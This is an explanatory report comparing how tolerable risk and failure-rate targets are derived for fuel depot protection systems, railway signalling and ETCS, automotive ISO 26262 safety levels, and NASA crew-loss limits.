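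The companies' decisions varied much less than their estimates. The review lists SIL 2 as the target for 11 of the 15 sites. At six or more of these, the calculated shortfall was small enough for SIL 1 or for a system with no SIL. This suggests that the companies chose SIL 2 as much out of caution, or a shared view of good practice, as because of the calculations. HSE preferred automatic shut-off systems with a SIL rating wherever possible. Chambers and colleagues thought that recommending better protection was a good position, given the problems with the data. Choosing extra protection is sensible for a fuel depot, but it makes the agreement on SIL 2 weak evidence that LOPA gives consistent results.

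After the 2009 guidance, regulators asked the 50 British sites with such tanks for new studies. Chambers and Pearson found more supporting evidence in these than before, but many of the same errors. Some studies still gave operators an error rate of 0.001, which HSE's specialists considered very low unless strong evidence supported it. One engineer said his company kept a record of the error probabilities it used, but he didn't know where they came from, only that the company had always used them.

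## How are tolerable hazard rates set for railway signalling?

In European railways, one organisation sets the tolerable hazard rate and another has to meet it, whereas at a fuel depot the same company usually does both. Under the standards EN 50126 and EN 50129, the railway authority analyses the risk and sets the highest rate per hour at which it will accept a specified hazard. The supplier then has to show that its equipment meets that rate. According to *Railway applications*, a 2001 report on allocating safety requirements, the authority's task ends there. The supplier designs the system, works out what could cause each hazard and divides the rate among the subsystems. The standards describe this procedure but don't specify the rate, and *EN 50126-2:2017* defines no targets for specific railway applications.

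### Hazards and accidents

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, and an accident is an event that harms someone. A signal showing green while a train occupies the track ahead is a hazard, and the collision that may follow is an accident. Whether the trains collide depends on how soon the next train passes the signal, how fast it is going and whether its driver sees the train ahead in time. The signal's supplier controls none of this, so the limit is set on false green signals, which depend on its equipment, rather than on collisions, which would make it answerable for timetables and drivers.

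The railway can affect what happens after the hazard arises. The signalling journal SIGNAL+DRAHT (2012) gives the example of limiting a train's speed as it approaches the end of its authorised stretch of track. If the limit is low enough, an emergency brake can stop an overrunning train before it reaches the danger point.

The EEIG ERTMS Users Group, which represents railways, uses the system's boundary to decide which failures need a rate. Its *Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis for Interoperability* (2005) defines a system hazard as a failure that could lead to an accident and appears at one of the system's outputs, such as the braking command or the driver's display. A broken component inside the system is a cause of a hazard, and the supplier has to deal with it.

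### Three principles for choosing the rate

A French rule requires a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good" as the existing one. Suppose the old signals on a line showed a false green three times in 30 million hours. The new ones may then do so at most 10^-7 times per hour. Nobody has to decide how many deaths are tolerable, but the railway needs a record of a comparable system. With only three events, the old signals' true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.25 × 10^-7 to 2.5 × 10^-7 per hour. Because the new system has to be as good only overall, designers can accept one hazard more often if they make another rarer.

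Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the yearly death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is school-age children. The usual figure for this rate is 2 × 10^-4, and the principle allows any one technical system to add a twentieth of it:

2 × 10^-4 / 20 = 10^-5 deaths per person per year

Unlike GAMAB, this gives a limit for a system that has no predecessor.

The third principle, from Britain, is to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It yields a numeric target only after someone has estimated the cost of better equipment.

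### From a yearly risk to an hourly rate

A limit such as 10^-5 per person per year is no use to a supplier until the authority has converted it into a hazard rate. If a passenger makes N journeys a year, the conversion is

h = I / (N × (E + D) × C × F)

where h is the tolerable hazard rate per hour and I is the yearly risk of death that the authority allows from this hazard. E is the length of a journey in hours, D is the time the hazard lasts before someone removes it, C is the probability that it causes an accident, and F is the probability that the accident kills this passenger. E and D are added together because the hazard can arise during the journey or exist already when the journey begins.

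For example, take a commuter who makes 500 one-hour journeys a year. The authority allows the whole railway 10^-5 and gives false green signals 1% of that, or 10^-7. It assumes that one false green in ten causes a collision, and that a collision kills 2% of the passengers. If staff notice a false green almost at once, D is close to zero and

h = 10^-7 / (500 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.02) = 10^-7 per hour

for all the signals on the route together. If a false green lasts nine hours, E + D rises from one hour to ten and the limit falls to 10^-8.

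The choice of person matters even more. For a train driver who works 1,800 hours a year and has a 50% chance of dying if there is a collision, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10^-9 when staff notice at once, which is 90 times stricter than the commuter's limit.

### What counts as one system?

MEM doesn't define where one system ends and the next begins, so the limit depends on where the authority draws the boundary. The example treats the railway as one system. If the authority treated signalling as a separate system, MEM would allow signalling the full 10^-5, and the commuter's limit for false greens would be 100 times looser. Treating signals, brakes and doors as three systems would triple the railway's total allowance.

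The one-twentieth fraction has the same weakness, because it assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems. If each system just met its limit, together they would match the baseline death rate of 2 × 10^-4 per year, and every further system would add to that. The baseline can also change for reasons unrelated to the technology, as with the US nuclear health objectives.

MEM also limits only individual risk, so the limit is the same however many passengers a line carries. It protects every passenger equally, and no railway can use a bad safety record to justify a looser limit, so it is a reasonable ceiling for a whole railway. It is a poor way to choose the rate for a piece of signalling, because that rate depends more on how the authority divides the ceiling than on the ceiling itself.

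### The European Train Control System

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers how fast and how far they may go, and applies the brakes if they exceed those limits. UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers that includes Alstom and Siemens, publishes the safety targets for ETCS. Its *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) defines the system's core hazard as exceeding the safe speed or distance given to ETCS.

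UNISIG's 2009 version gave a maximum rate for this hazard of 2 × 10^-9 per hour per train. The railways had set the figure, and the safety authorities of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had approved it. UNISIG explains only briefly that the rate came from considering how the core hazard would affect a passenger on the train.

UNISIG divided the tolerable hazard rate equally among equipment on the train, equipment beside the track and the transmission of messages between them. Since the train and the trackside each carry out part of the transmission, it then split the transmission's third equally between the two.

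| Part | Own functions, per hour | Half of transmission, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board | 0.67 × 10^-9 | 0.33 × 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| Trackside | 0.67 × 10^-9 | 0.33 × 10^-9 | 10^-9 |

European rules required the train and the trackside to have equal total tolerable hazard rates. UNISIG split the transmission share equally between them, so their totals would have been equal whatever the size of that share, and the choice of a third was a convention.

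The 2023 version states the two totals as separate limits. Every train's onboard equipment must meet 10^-9, because the train may run in several countries. A railway can accept a looser limit for its trackside equipment if a risk assessment shows that this is safe enough and puts no extra demands on other parts of the system. The onboard limit applies to each train separately. If 10,000 trains each ran 5,000 hours a year and their onboard equipment only just met the limit, the core hazard would arise from that equipment about once in 20 years.

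The rate also excludes mistakes by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that ETCS was not designed to catch. UNISIG gives no numerical target for deliberate attacks on the radio link, for much the same reason that US nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their goals.

UNISIG's limits are much looser in modes where ETCS has little information about the safe speed and the driver has more responsibility. For instance, UNISIG allows the equipment to fail to display a warning up to 10^-4 times per hour, which is 100,000 times the onboard limit for the core hazard.

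### German and British rates for the same hazards

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, carried out a full derivation for an ETCS pilot line. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *Justification Report for the Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis* (2005) reproduces it.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tolerable risk from ETCS, based on statistics | 2.3 × 10^-10 deaths per passenger-hour |
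| 70%, for the functions the pilot line uses | 1.61 × 10^-10 |
| 10% of that, for random failures and handling errors | 1.61 × 10^-11 |
| Equal shares for 13 hazards | 1.24 × 10^-12 |
| Divided by a 1% chance that an accident at 200 km/h kills a given passenger | 1.24 × 10^-10 hazards per hour |

The calculation needs no figure for a passenger's yearly travel, because the tolerable risk is already per hour. The analysts assumed that every hazard causes an accident, which makes the limit stricter. For trains restricted to 40 km/h, they put the chance of death at 0.04%, which loosened the limit to 3.1 × 10^-9. They also merged five pairs of closely related hazards, such as showing a driver the wrong speed limit and failing to enforce the right one. Counting these separately would have given 18 hazards and a limit of 8.9 × 10^-11 at 200 km/h.

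The German figures allow a rough check of the ETCS rate. If the pilot line had used every function and all the hazards had shared one limit, the result would have been 2.3 × 10^-10 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 2.3 × 10^-9 per hour, close to the European 2 × 10^-9. This makes the European figure more plausible but doesn't show where it came from. The German list includes hazards outside the core hazard, and the European limits were already in force when the users group published the analysis.

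British specialists went through the same list of hazards and chose most of their rates by judgement. For the core functions of train control they chose 10^-9, which they described as the highest integrity "realistically achieved". They based that figure on what suppliers can build, without calculating harm to passengers.

| Hazard | Germany at 200 km/h, per hour | Britain, per hour | British limit divided by German |
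|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS wrongly authorises a train to move | 1.24 × 10^-10 | 10^-9 | 8 |
| Speed limit at track works not enforced | 1.61 × 10^-12 | 10^-7 | 62,000 |
| Permission to proceed not withdrawn | 1.24 × 10^-10 | 10^-4 | 800,000 |

Much of the gap in the last row comes from different assumptions about what else protects the train. The British specialists expected staff to warn the driver by voice radio as well, and noted that a stricter limit would greatly increase the cost of the radio network. The German calculation did not count any such protection. Deutsche Bahn found that its limits could be relaxed by a factor of up to ten once analysts allowed for local operating conditions and for causes that several hazards share.

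These differences are a practical problem for manufacturers, because a train that crosses a border carries the same onboard equipment into a country that may have analysed the risk differently. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group warned that separate national analyses could jeopardise the use of trains across borders. It wanted common rates so that one country could accept a train without repeating another's checks, but in 2005 it could not agree on them.

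### The EU's design targets

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* set common targets for the failure of individual functions. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the limit is 10^-9 failures per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is 10^-7. "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first. If a driver or another device could still prevent the accident, the designer may use a looser target after showing that the result is equally safe.

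The targets apply to electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones, but not to purely mechanical systems or to a country's railway as a whole. The EU rail agency's *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) explains that the numbers cover random hardware failures and that manufacturers must control design errors through recognised development processes. Companies don't have to use the targets and can instead follow an established code of practice or compare the new system with an accepted one.

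The main purpose of these targets was mutual recognition, under which one country accepts equipment that another has assessed. The European Commission therefore made them the strictest that a country can normally demand. Otherwise a country could require 10^-10 and keep out a train that its neighbours had approved. A country may still set a stricter target in a national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety, an exception that resembles GAMAB. A designer may likewise use a looser target by showing that the existing level will not fall.

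The regulation gives no calculation for either number. Jovicic writes that they correspond to the safety levels railways already had, and that these are similar to the levels in civil aviation. He adds that railways are too complex and varied to define one acceptable risk for everything that affects their safety. Without such a total, there is no overall risk to divide among individual functions, and the regulation doesn't limit how many functions may each use the full 10^-9.

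This probably matters little for the individual passenger. If each failure killed 1% of the passengers on board, a commuter who travels 500 hours a year would face an annual risk of death of 5 × 10^-9 from each function that just met the target. It would take 2,000 such functions to reach the 10^-5 that MEM allows.

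## What lies behind automotive safety integrity levels?

Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) are grades that a car manufacturer assigns to its own hazards, whereas a railway supplier has to meet a hazard rate that someone else has set. The grades run from A, the least demanding, to D, and determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system. Only the electronic hardware also has to meet a maximum failure rate. ASILs come from ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018.

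ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a guide to the rest of the standard, explains why IEC 61508 did not fit. IEC 61508 assumes that engineers can add designated safety functions to a plant, often in a separate protection system. In a car, safety depends on how the steering, brakes and other controls themselves behave. IEC 61508 also expresses its SILs as probabilities, whereas an ASIL is mainly a set of measures against systematic failures.

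### Severity, exposure and controllability

The analyst imagines a malfunction, such as an airbag inflating for no reason, in a particular driving situation. They then rate how badly people could be hurt, how often drivers are in that situation, and how many of the people involved could avoid the harm. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) lists the classes from the 2011 edition.

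| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for nearly all drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, possibly life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for nearly all drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
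| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

Exposure rates how common the driving situation is, not how likely the fault is, so a fault that almost never happens still gets E4 if it would be dangerous on an ordinary road.

The three ratings together determine the level. QM stands for quality management, which means that the manufacturer's normal engineering practices are enough.

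| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that adding the three class numbers gives the same levels as this table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, and so is any event with a zero rating. Above QM, raising any one rating by a class therefore raises the level by one. Only one of the 36 combinations reaches D, and half are QM. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists failed brake lights as an example of level B and the loss of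 both rear lights as level A.

In one illustrative fault, an electric steering motor turns the wheels fully to one side while the car is travelling at 100 km/h. The crash could kill (S3), many people drive that fast on almost every trip (E4), and few drivers could keep the car on the road (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the steering must be developed to level D.

The second fault weakens the brakes only when the car is towing a heavy trailer down a long mountain road. The fault could also kill (S3), but nearly all drivers do this kind of towing less than once a year (E1). If fewer than 90% of them could stop safely (C3), the sum is 7 and the level is A. If 95% could (C2), the sum is 6 and the fault requires no special safety measures, even though it can kill. Someone who tows a trailer down that road every weekend faces far more danger than the rating reflects. If most drivers did the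 same, exposure would be at least E3, and the C3 version of the fault would be level C.

### A risk equation with no stated limit

Adding class numbers makes sense if each step multiplies the probability by about the same factor, and ten is a reasonable approximation. Ten fits the controllability classes well, since at most 1% of people fail to avoid harm in C1, at most 10% in C2 and possibly everyone in C3. The exposure classes are less regular. For someone who makes 700 trips a year, the three steps from once a year to every trip average a factor of nine, but the last step, from once a month to every trip, is a factor of nearly 60.

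Adding the numbers is therefore a rough way of multiplying probabilities, like the calculation for a chemical plant:

λ × e × c ≤ F

where λ is the rate at which the fault occurs, e is the share of driving time spent in the dangerous situation, c is the share of people who fail to avoid harm, and F is the tolerable rate of accidents of that severity. If e falls by a factor of ten, λ can rise by a factor of ten, and the hazard drops by one level. Severity counts in the same way, so the table in effect tolerates an S2 accident ten times as often as an S3 accident. Aviation's severity classes are mostly a factor of 100 apart.

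A chemical company has to choose a value for F before it can calculate anything, but ISO 26262 never gives one. The standard, as quoted by Schildbach, defines an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". *Risk Management Core* (2023) likewise describes the standard's risk assessment as implicit, and notes that a single ASIL combines the amount of risk reduction with the integrity of the function that provides it.

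### The hardware targets

ISO (2018) does set numeric targets in the hardware part of the standard. They limit how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement, such as that the steering must never turn without a command. The rate should be below 10^-8 per hour for a level D goal and below 10^-7 per hour for a level B or C goal. Level A has no target. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) describes the targets as required for levels C and D but only recommended for B.

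The rate is an average over a vehicle's lifetime operating hours. *In Compliance* uses 9,500 hours as a typical life. At the level D limit, a given car has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of violating the goal in that time.

In Compliance also works through an electric steering system. One chip that drives the motor has an estimated failure rate of 28 × 10^-9 per hour, nearly three times the whole level D limit. A check on the motor current can cut the power when it detects a fault. If the check catches 90% of the chip's failures, the remaining rate is

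28 × 10^-9 × 0.1 = 2.8 × 10^-9 per hour

This would still use 28% of a level D limit. The 90% comes from guidance in the standard, not from tests of this steering system. The engineers must also allow for failures of the check itself.

ISO explains how to use its printed targets but does not derive them. A manufacturer can instead base its target on field data or calculations for a similar, well-trusted design, and ISO expects manufacturers to use the printed numbers mainly when they have no other source. If a trusted steering system had violated its safety goal twice in a billion hours, the target for its successor would be 2 × 10^-9 per hour, five times stricter than the printed one. ISO defines a sufficiently low risk as one comparable to the risks of products "already in use and known to be safe", which is close to the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as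 the old one.

ISO also warns that the targets have no "absolute significance" and says they are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. There appears to be no published derivation of 10^-8 or 10^-7. Both are boundaries between SILs on the hourly scale of IEC 61508, so the drafters may have taken them from that standard.

The targets assume that engineers use failure rates from handbooks. ISO regards these rates as pessimistic, so a design that only just meets its target on paper should fail less often in practice. But several rules make the targets less strict than they look. If a function depends on several systems, up to ten of them may each have the full 10^-8 target, for a total of 10^-7. A manufacturer that misses its target can still argue that the design is safe. Aviation rules almost never allow designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, but ISO can accept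 a part whose failure alone would violate a level D goal if the manufacturer takes special measures, such as making the part stronger than necessary.

ISO does limit how much of the risk can come from such failures. At level D, faults that can violate the safety goal by themselves may account for no more than 1% of the failure rate of the relevant hardware. The limits are 3% for level C and 10% for level B. Since these limits are ratios, hardware that meets them would still do so if every failure rate in the handbook were wrong by the same factor.

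Manufacturers can also assess each part separately instead of adding up the failure rates. Parts in the strictest class must then fail less than 10^-10 times per hour, which is the level D target divided by 100. British aviation regulators also divided their total by 100. ISO lets a manufacturer divide by a different number if it can justify one, for example from the number of safety-related parts.

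### Working backwards to the tolerable risk

The hardware targets make it possible to estimate the missing F. Suppose a hazard can kill and nobody could control it, so c is 1. Let e be 1 for E4 and fall by a factor of ten with each lower class. The target then allows an accident rate of λ × e.

Schildbach also reports limits for components already in use elsewhere that a manufacturer wants to adopt without redeveloping them under the standard. Their record must show an incident rate below 10^-9 per hour for level D, and the limit rises by a factor of ten for each lower level.

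| Exposure | Level | Hardware target per hour | Accidents allowed per hour | Limit for proven components | Accidents allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | D | 10^-8 | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| E3 | C | 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 10^-8 | 10^-9 |
| E2 | B | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| E1 | A | None | No limit | 10^-6 | 10^-9 |

The limits for proven components follow the grading table exactly, and all imply the same tolerable risk. The hardware targets, however, imply one tolerable risk for levels C and D and a stricter one for level B, and level A has no target. If the drafters had calculated the targets from a single tolerable risk, level B's would be 10^-6 and level A's would be 10^-5. More likely, they chose round numbers that engineers could work with.

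Crash and traffic statistics have improved some of the scheme's ratings. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes a catalogue in which the German car industry association used statistical data to assign exposure classes to common driving situations. Khastgir and colleagues mention an American guideline, SAE J2980, with a table that rates severity by speed and type of collision. But no published study seems to use crash records to calculate the total risk allowed under the ASIL table.

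The level D target can be roughly compared with minimum endogenous mortality, the railway principle that allows one technical system to add up to 10^-5 to a person's yearly risk of death. If a car violated one safety goal at the level D rate of 10^-8 per hour, and every violation killed the driver, someone who drove 300 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 3 × 10^-6. Three such goals would stay within the railway limit, but four would exceed it. The level D target is therefore in a plausible range for the individual driver, but ISO 26262 does not limit how many safety goals a car may have.

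### What the target would allow across a large fleet

The target looks less strict when it applies to a whole country. Imagine 280 million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, whose hardware violates one level D goal at exactly the permitted rate:

280,000,000 × 300 × 10^-8 = 840 violations per year

These cars would be in use for 84 billion hours a year, nearly 3,000 times the roughly 29 million hours a year that large Western-built jets flew between 1990 and 2002. Yet the cars' limit of 10^-8 per hour is ten times looser than the one for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. For the whole fleet to have no more than one violation a year, the target would have to be 1.2 × 10^-11 per hour. Whoever chose 10^-8 can't have been trying to make such failures practically unknown in a fleet of that size.

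The figure of 840 assumes that every car has the same hazard and only just meets the target, so it is not a forecast. Schildbach writes that the systems manufacturers build are far better than the targets. But a car has many safety goals, and the target leaves out design errors and software, for which the standard sets no failure rate.

Not all 840 violations would kill someone. The steering might fail in a car park, or when the driver has room to stop. C3 covers any hazard that fewer than 90% of people can control, including those that nobody can. If 60% of the violations happened at dangerous speeds and 30% of those killed someone, there would be about 150 fatal accidents a year. Both percentages are invented, and ISO 26262 doesn't require an estimate of either.

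### How much experts disagree

The grading scheme works only if different analysts give the same hazard similar ratings. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with 12 specialists from North America and Europe, eight of whom had taken part in international technical committee discussions on ISO 26262. The specialists split into three groups of four and rated two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other, it braked unexpectedly.

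In the first round, all three groups chose different levels for each hazard, ranging from A to C for the collision and from QM to B for the braking. The researchers then moved some participants between groups and repeated the exercise. Two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower. If each level represents a factor of ten, the groups disagreed about the risk by a factor of about 1,000. All three had given the collision the highest severity, so the gap came entirely from how they rated exposure and controllability.

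For the last two rounds, the participants received rules that based severity and controllability on measurable quantities, such as the pod's speed and its distance from the obstacle. In the third round, the groups still chose three different levels for each hazard, partly because they interpreted the rules differently. In the fourth, they all rated the unexpected braking as level A but disagreed about the collision by up to two levels.

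Even the agreement on level A was partly luck. Two groups had rated the severity S1 and the third S2. Level A requires the severity, exposure and controllability ratings to sum to 7, so the third group's ratings for exposure and controllability must have totalled one less than the other groups'.

Khastgir and colleagues conclude that their rules reduced the variation. The evidence for that is weak, because by the fourth round the participants had already discussed the same two hazards three times, and no group did all four rounds without the rules. The evidence that participants disagreed is stronger, but it comes from only 12 people and an unusual vehicle, a pod with no steering wheel or pedals. The participants had to apply a scale meant for drivers to a vehicle that had none. Experts might agree more about ordinary steering or brakes.

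Analysts may also be more likely to grade a hazard too low than too high. ISO tells them to classify hazards cautiously, but a higher level costs more to meet. At levels C and D, for instance, the 2011 edition highly recommends testing the finished software against the model that engineers designed it from, and Khastgir and colleagues say this testing adds considerable cost. They think the pressure to keep costs down biases manufacturers towards lower levels.

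*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that manufacturers record the evidence behind each controllability rating, including tests with deliberately introduced faults and studies of human observers. A reviewer could then check why an analyst chose C2 over C3. That choice alone can lower a hazard from level D to level C and loosen its hardware target by a factor of ten.

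## How did NASA set limits on the probability of losing a crew?

NASA, the US space agency, states its limits as the probability of losing the crew on one mission. Its missions are rare. The Space Shuttle flew only 135 times in 30 years, while a large country's cars run for billions of hours a year. NASA also accepts far more risk than the other fields do. Its limit for the first Moon landings of its Artemis programme is 1 in 30. By comparison, an airliner that just met the original British limit for all its systems, 10^-7 per hour, would crash from a system failure on one ten-hour flight in a million.

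### Estimates for the Shuttle

In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle. Engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

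Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of a loss by then was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers', so a single accident discredited the managers' figure but was compatible with the engineers'. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects several other predictions. The table shows how many losses each implies over the whole programme.

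| Estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Full risk assessment | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
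| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The comparison makes the later assessments look a little worse than it should, because they described the Shuttle after engineers had improved it. According to *Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the National Research Council told NASA after Challenger that it relied too heavily on qualitative judgements of risk and should use methods such as PRA more.

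### The risk in hindsight

NASA later estimated how dangerous the early Shuttle flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the Shuttle's latest PRA, which included lessons from 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at important points in the programme. Benjamin and colleagues report her result for the first flight as 1 in 12. collectSPACE, a space history site, reports slightly higher risks from NASA's internal study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

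At those rates, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of one or none was about 25%, so the record is consistent with the study. But the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 now looks about ten times too low.

Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over those 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger then cut the total risk by about 40%. Later, to comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle during launch, and the risk rose by about 80%. Columbia was lost after a piece of foam pierced its wing, and the changes that followed cut the risk by about 35%. With other improvements, the risk fell almost tenfold overall.

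Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the shuttle's risk, leaving out what engineers learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They concluded that just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the real risk was about five times what even a detailed PRA would have predicted. If the real risk was 1 in 10, the PRA would have given about 1 in 50.

### Limits for the Shuttle's successors

At first NASA set no fixed limit for the vehicles that would follow the Shuttle. Foust's *Weighing the risks of human spaceflight* describes an early document on making spacecraft safe enough for people, in which NASA told each programme's managers to choose their own target for the probability of bringing the crew home. NASA suggested that this could be as low as 0.99, or one lost crew in 100, for missions beyond Earth, but expected about 0.9999, or one in 10,000, for other missions.

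In May 2004 NASA's Astronaut Office asked for a tenfold reduction in the risk of a disaster during launch. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, the office reasoned that such a reduction was achievable and "should therefore represent a minimum safety benchmark". The British railway specialists who chose 10^-9 for train control had made a similar argument, based on what suppliers could build.

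Popular Science's *Astronauts Want a Next-Gen Ride 10 Times Safer Than the Shuttle* (2009) gives the astronauts' figure as 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 129 for the Shuttle. Ten times safer than 1 in 129 would be 1 in 1,290, and the astronauts' figure is that number rounded to the nearest power of ten. The Shuttle figure apparently counts only Challenger as a launch disaster, but the foam that hit Columbia also struck during launch. If Columbia counts, the record is 2 in 129, and a tenfold improvement gives only 1 in 645.

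NASA then hired private companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station under its Commercial Crew programme. The blog post *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk* gives the limit for these flights as one lost crew in 270 missions, with a separate limit of 1 in 1,000 for ascent or descent. The origin of the 270 is unclear, and it may be a coincidence that it is three times the 90 in the Shuttle's least favourable full risk assessment. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports that NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, gives a looser limit of 1 in 200 for a 210-day Commercial Crew mission. Both limits allow far more risk than the one in 10,000 that NASA had once expected.

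### Thresholds and goals

NASA sets both a safety threshold, which is the highest risk it will accept when a vehicle starts carrying people, and a safety goal, which is the lower risk it wants the programme to reach with experience. The committee advising US nuclear regulators had proposed similar pairs of risk levels in 1980.

The case for allowing more risk at the start is that new rockets become safer as they fly. Benjamin and colleagues found that the probability of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed hidden faults as they appeared. At that pace, a programme would need about 93 flights to get from a threshold of 1 in 100 to a goal of 1 in 500, which would take 46 years at two flights a year. The Shuttle's history also suggests that the improvement may come only after an accident.

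Benjamin and colleagues propose leaving a margin below the threshold for risks that nobody yet knows about or takes seriously enough. If the real risk is likely to be five times the calculated risk, as it was on the early Shuttle, a vehicle needs a calculated risk of 1 in 500 to meet a threshold of 1 in 100. But the multiple is hard to know in advance. It was about ten for the Soviet Union's Molniya and Soyuz rockets, three for the American Atlas, and close to one for the Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket.

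### Debris and the long stay in orbit

The two Commercial Crew limits can be used to work out how much risk is left for the time in orbit. If the 1 in 1,000 covers ascent and descent together, the rest of the mission gets

1/270 − 1/1,000 = 0.0027, or about 1 in 370

which is 73% of the total. If each of the two phases has its own 1 in 1,000, the rest gets about 1 in 590, or 46%.

Much of the danger in orbit comes from micrometeoroids and orbital debris, which are natural particles and fragments of old spacecraft that can pierce a capsule. John Honeycutt, the NASA manager who chaired the mission management team for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, said in March 2026 that they are the largest single risk in human spaceflight according to the agency's models. The risk grows with every day in orbit. If the probability of a fatal strike were 10^-5 per day (an invented figure), the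 risk would be about 1 in 7,000 over a two-week flight and 1 in 480 over 210 days. The 210-day risk would be 57% of the 1 in 270 limit.

Honeycutt doubted this ranking, because the events that destroyed both Shuttles happened during launch. "We can fool ourselves sometimes," he said. The Shuttle record is weak evidence against the models, since Shuttle flights were much shorter than a stay at the space station. But debris may rank first partly because analysts can estimate how much of it a capsule will meet, whereas they can't calculate the probability of a launch fault that nobody has noticed.

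### The Artemis limits

In March 2026, NASA's Inspector General published the agency's limits on the probability of losing a crew on a Moon landing mission. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that for the first two landings the limit is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. Operations at the Moon therefore account for three-quarters of the allowed risk, which leaves about 1 in 120 for everything else. The Inspector General puts the risk on the Apollo missions at 1 in 10. The new whole-mission limit is a third of that, but more than three times the 1 in 100 risk implied by the 0.99 in NASA's early document.

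NASA had already changed its plans when the report came out. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS, Raises Concerns About Crew* (2026) reports that Artemis III will now be a test in Earth orbit in 2027 and that Artemis IV is to make the first landing in 2028, with another landing planned that year. NASA does not appear to have published a newer limit on the probability of losing a crew.

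Two landings will provide little evidence of whether the missions meet the 1-in-30 limit. At a risk of 1 in 30, both crews would return safely 93% of the time. If the risk were as high as Apollo's, both would still return safely 81% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 30 would take about 90 missions without losing a crew.

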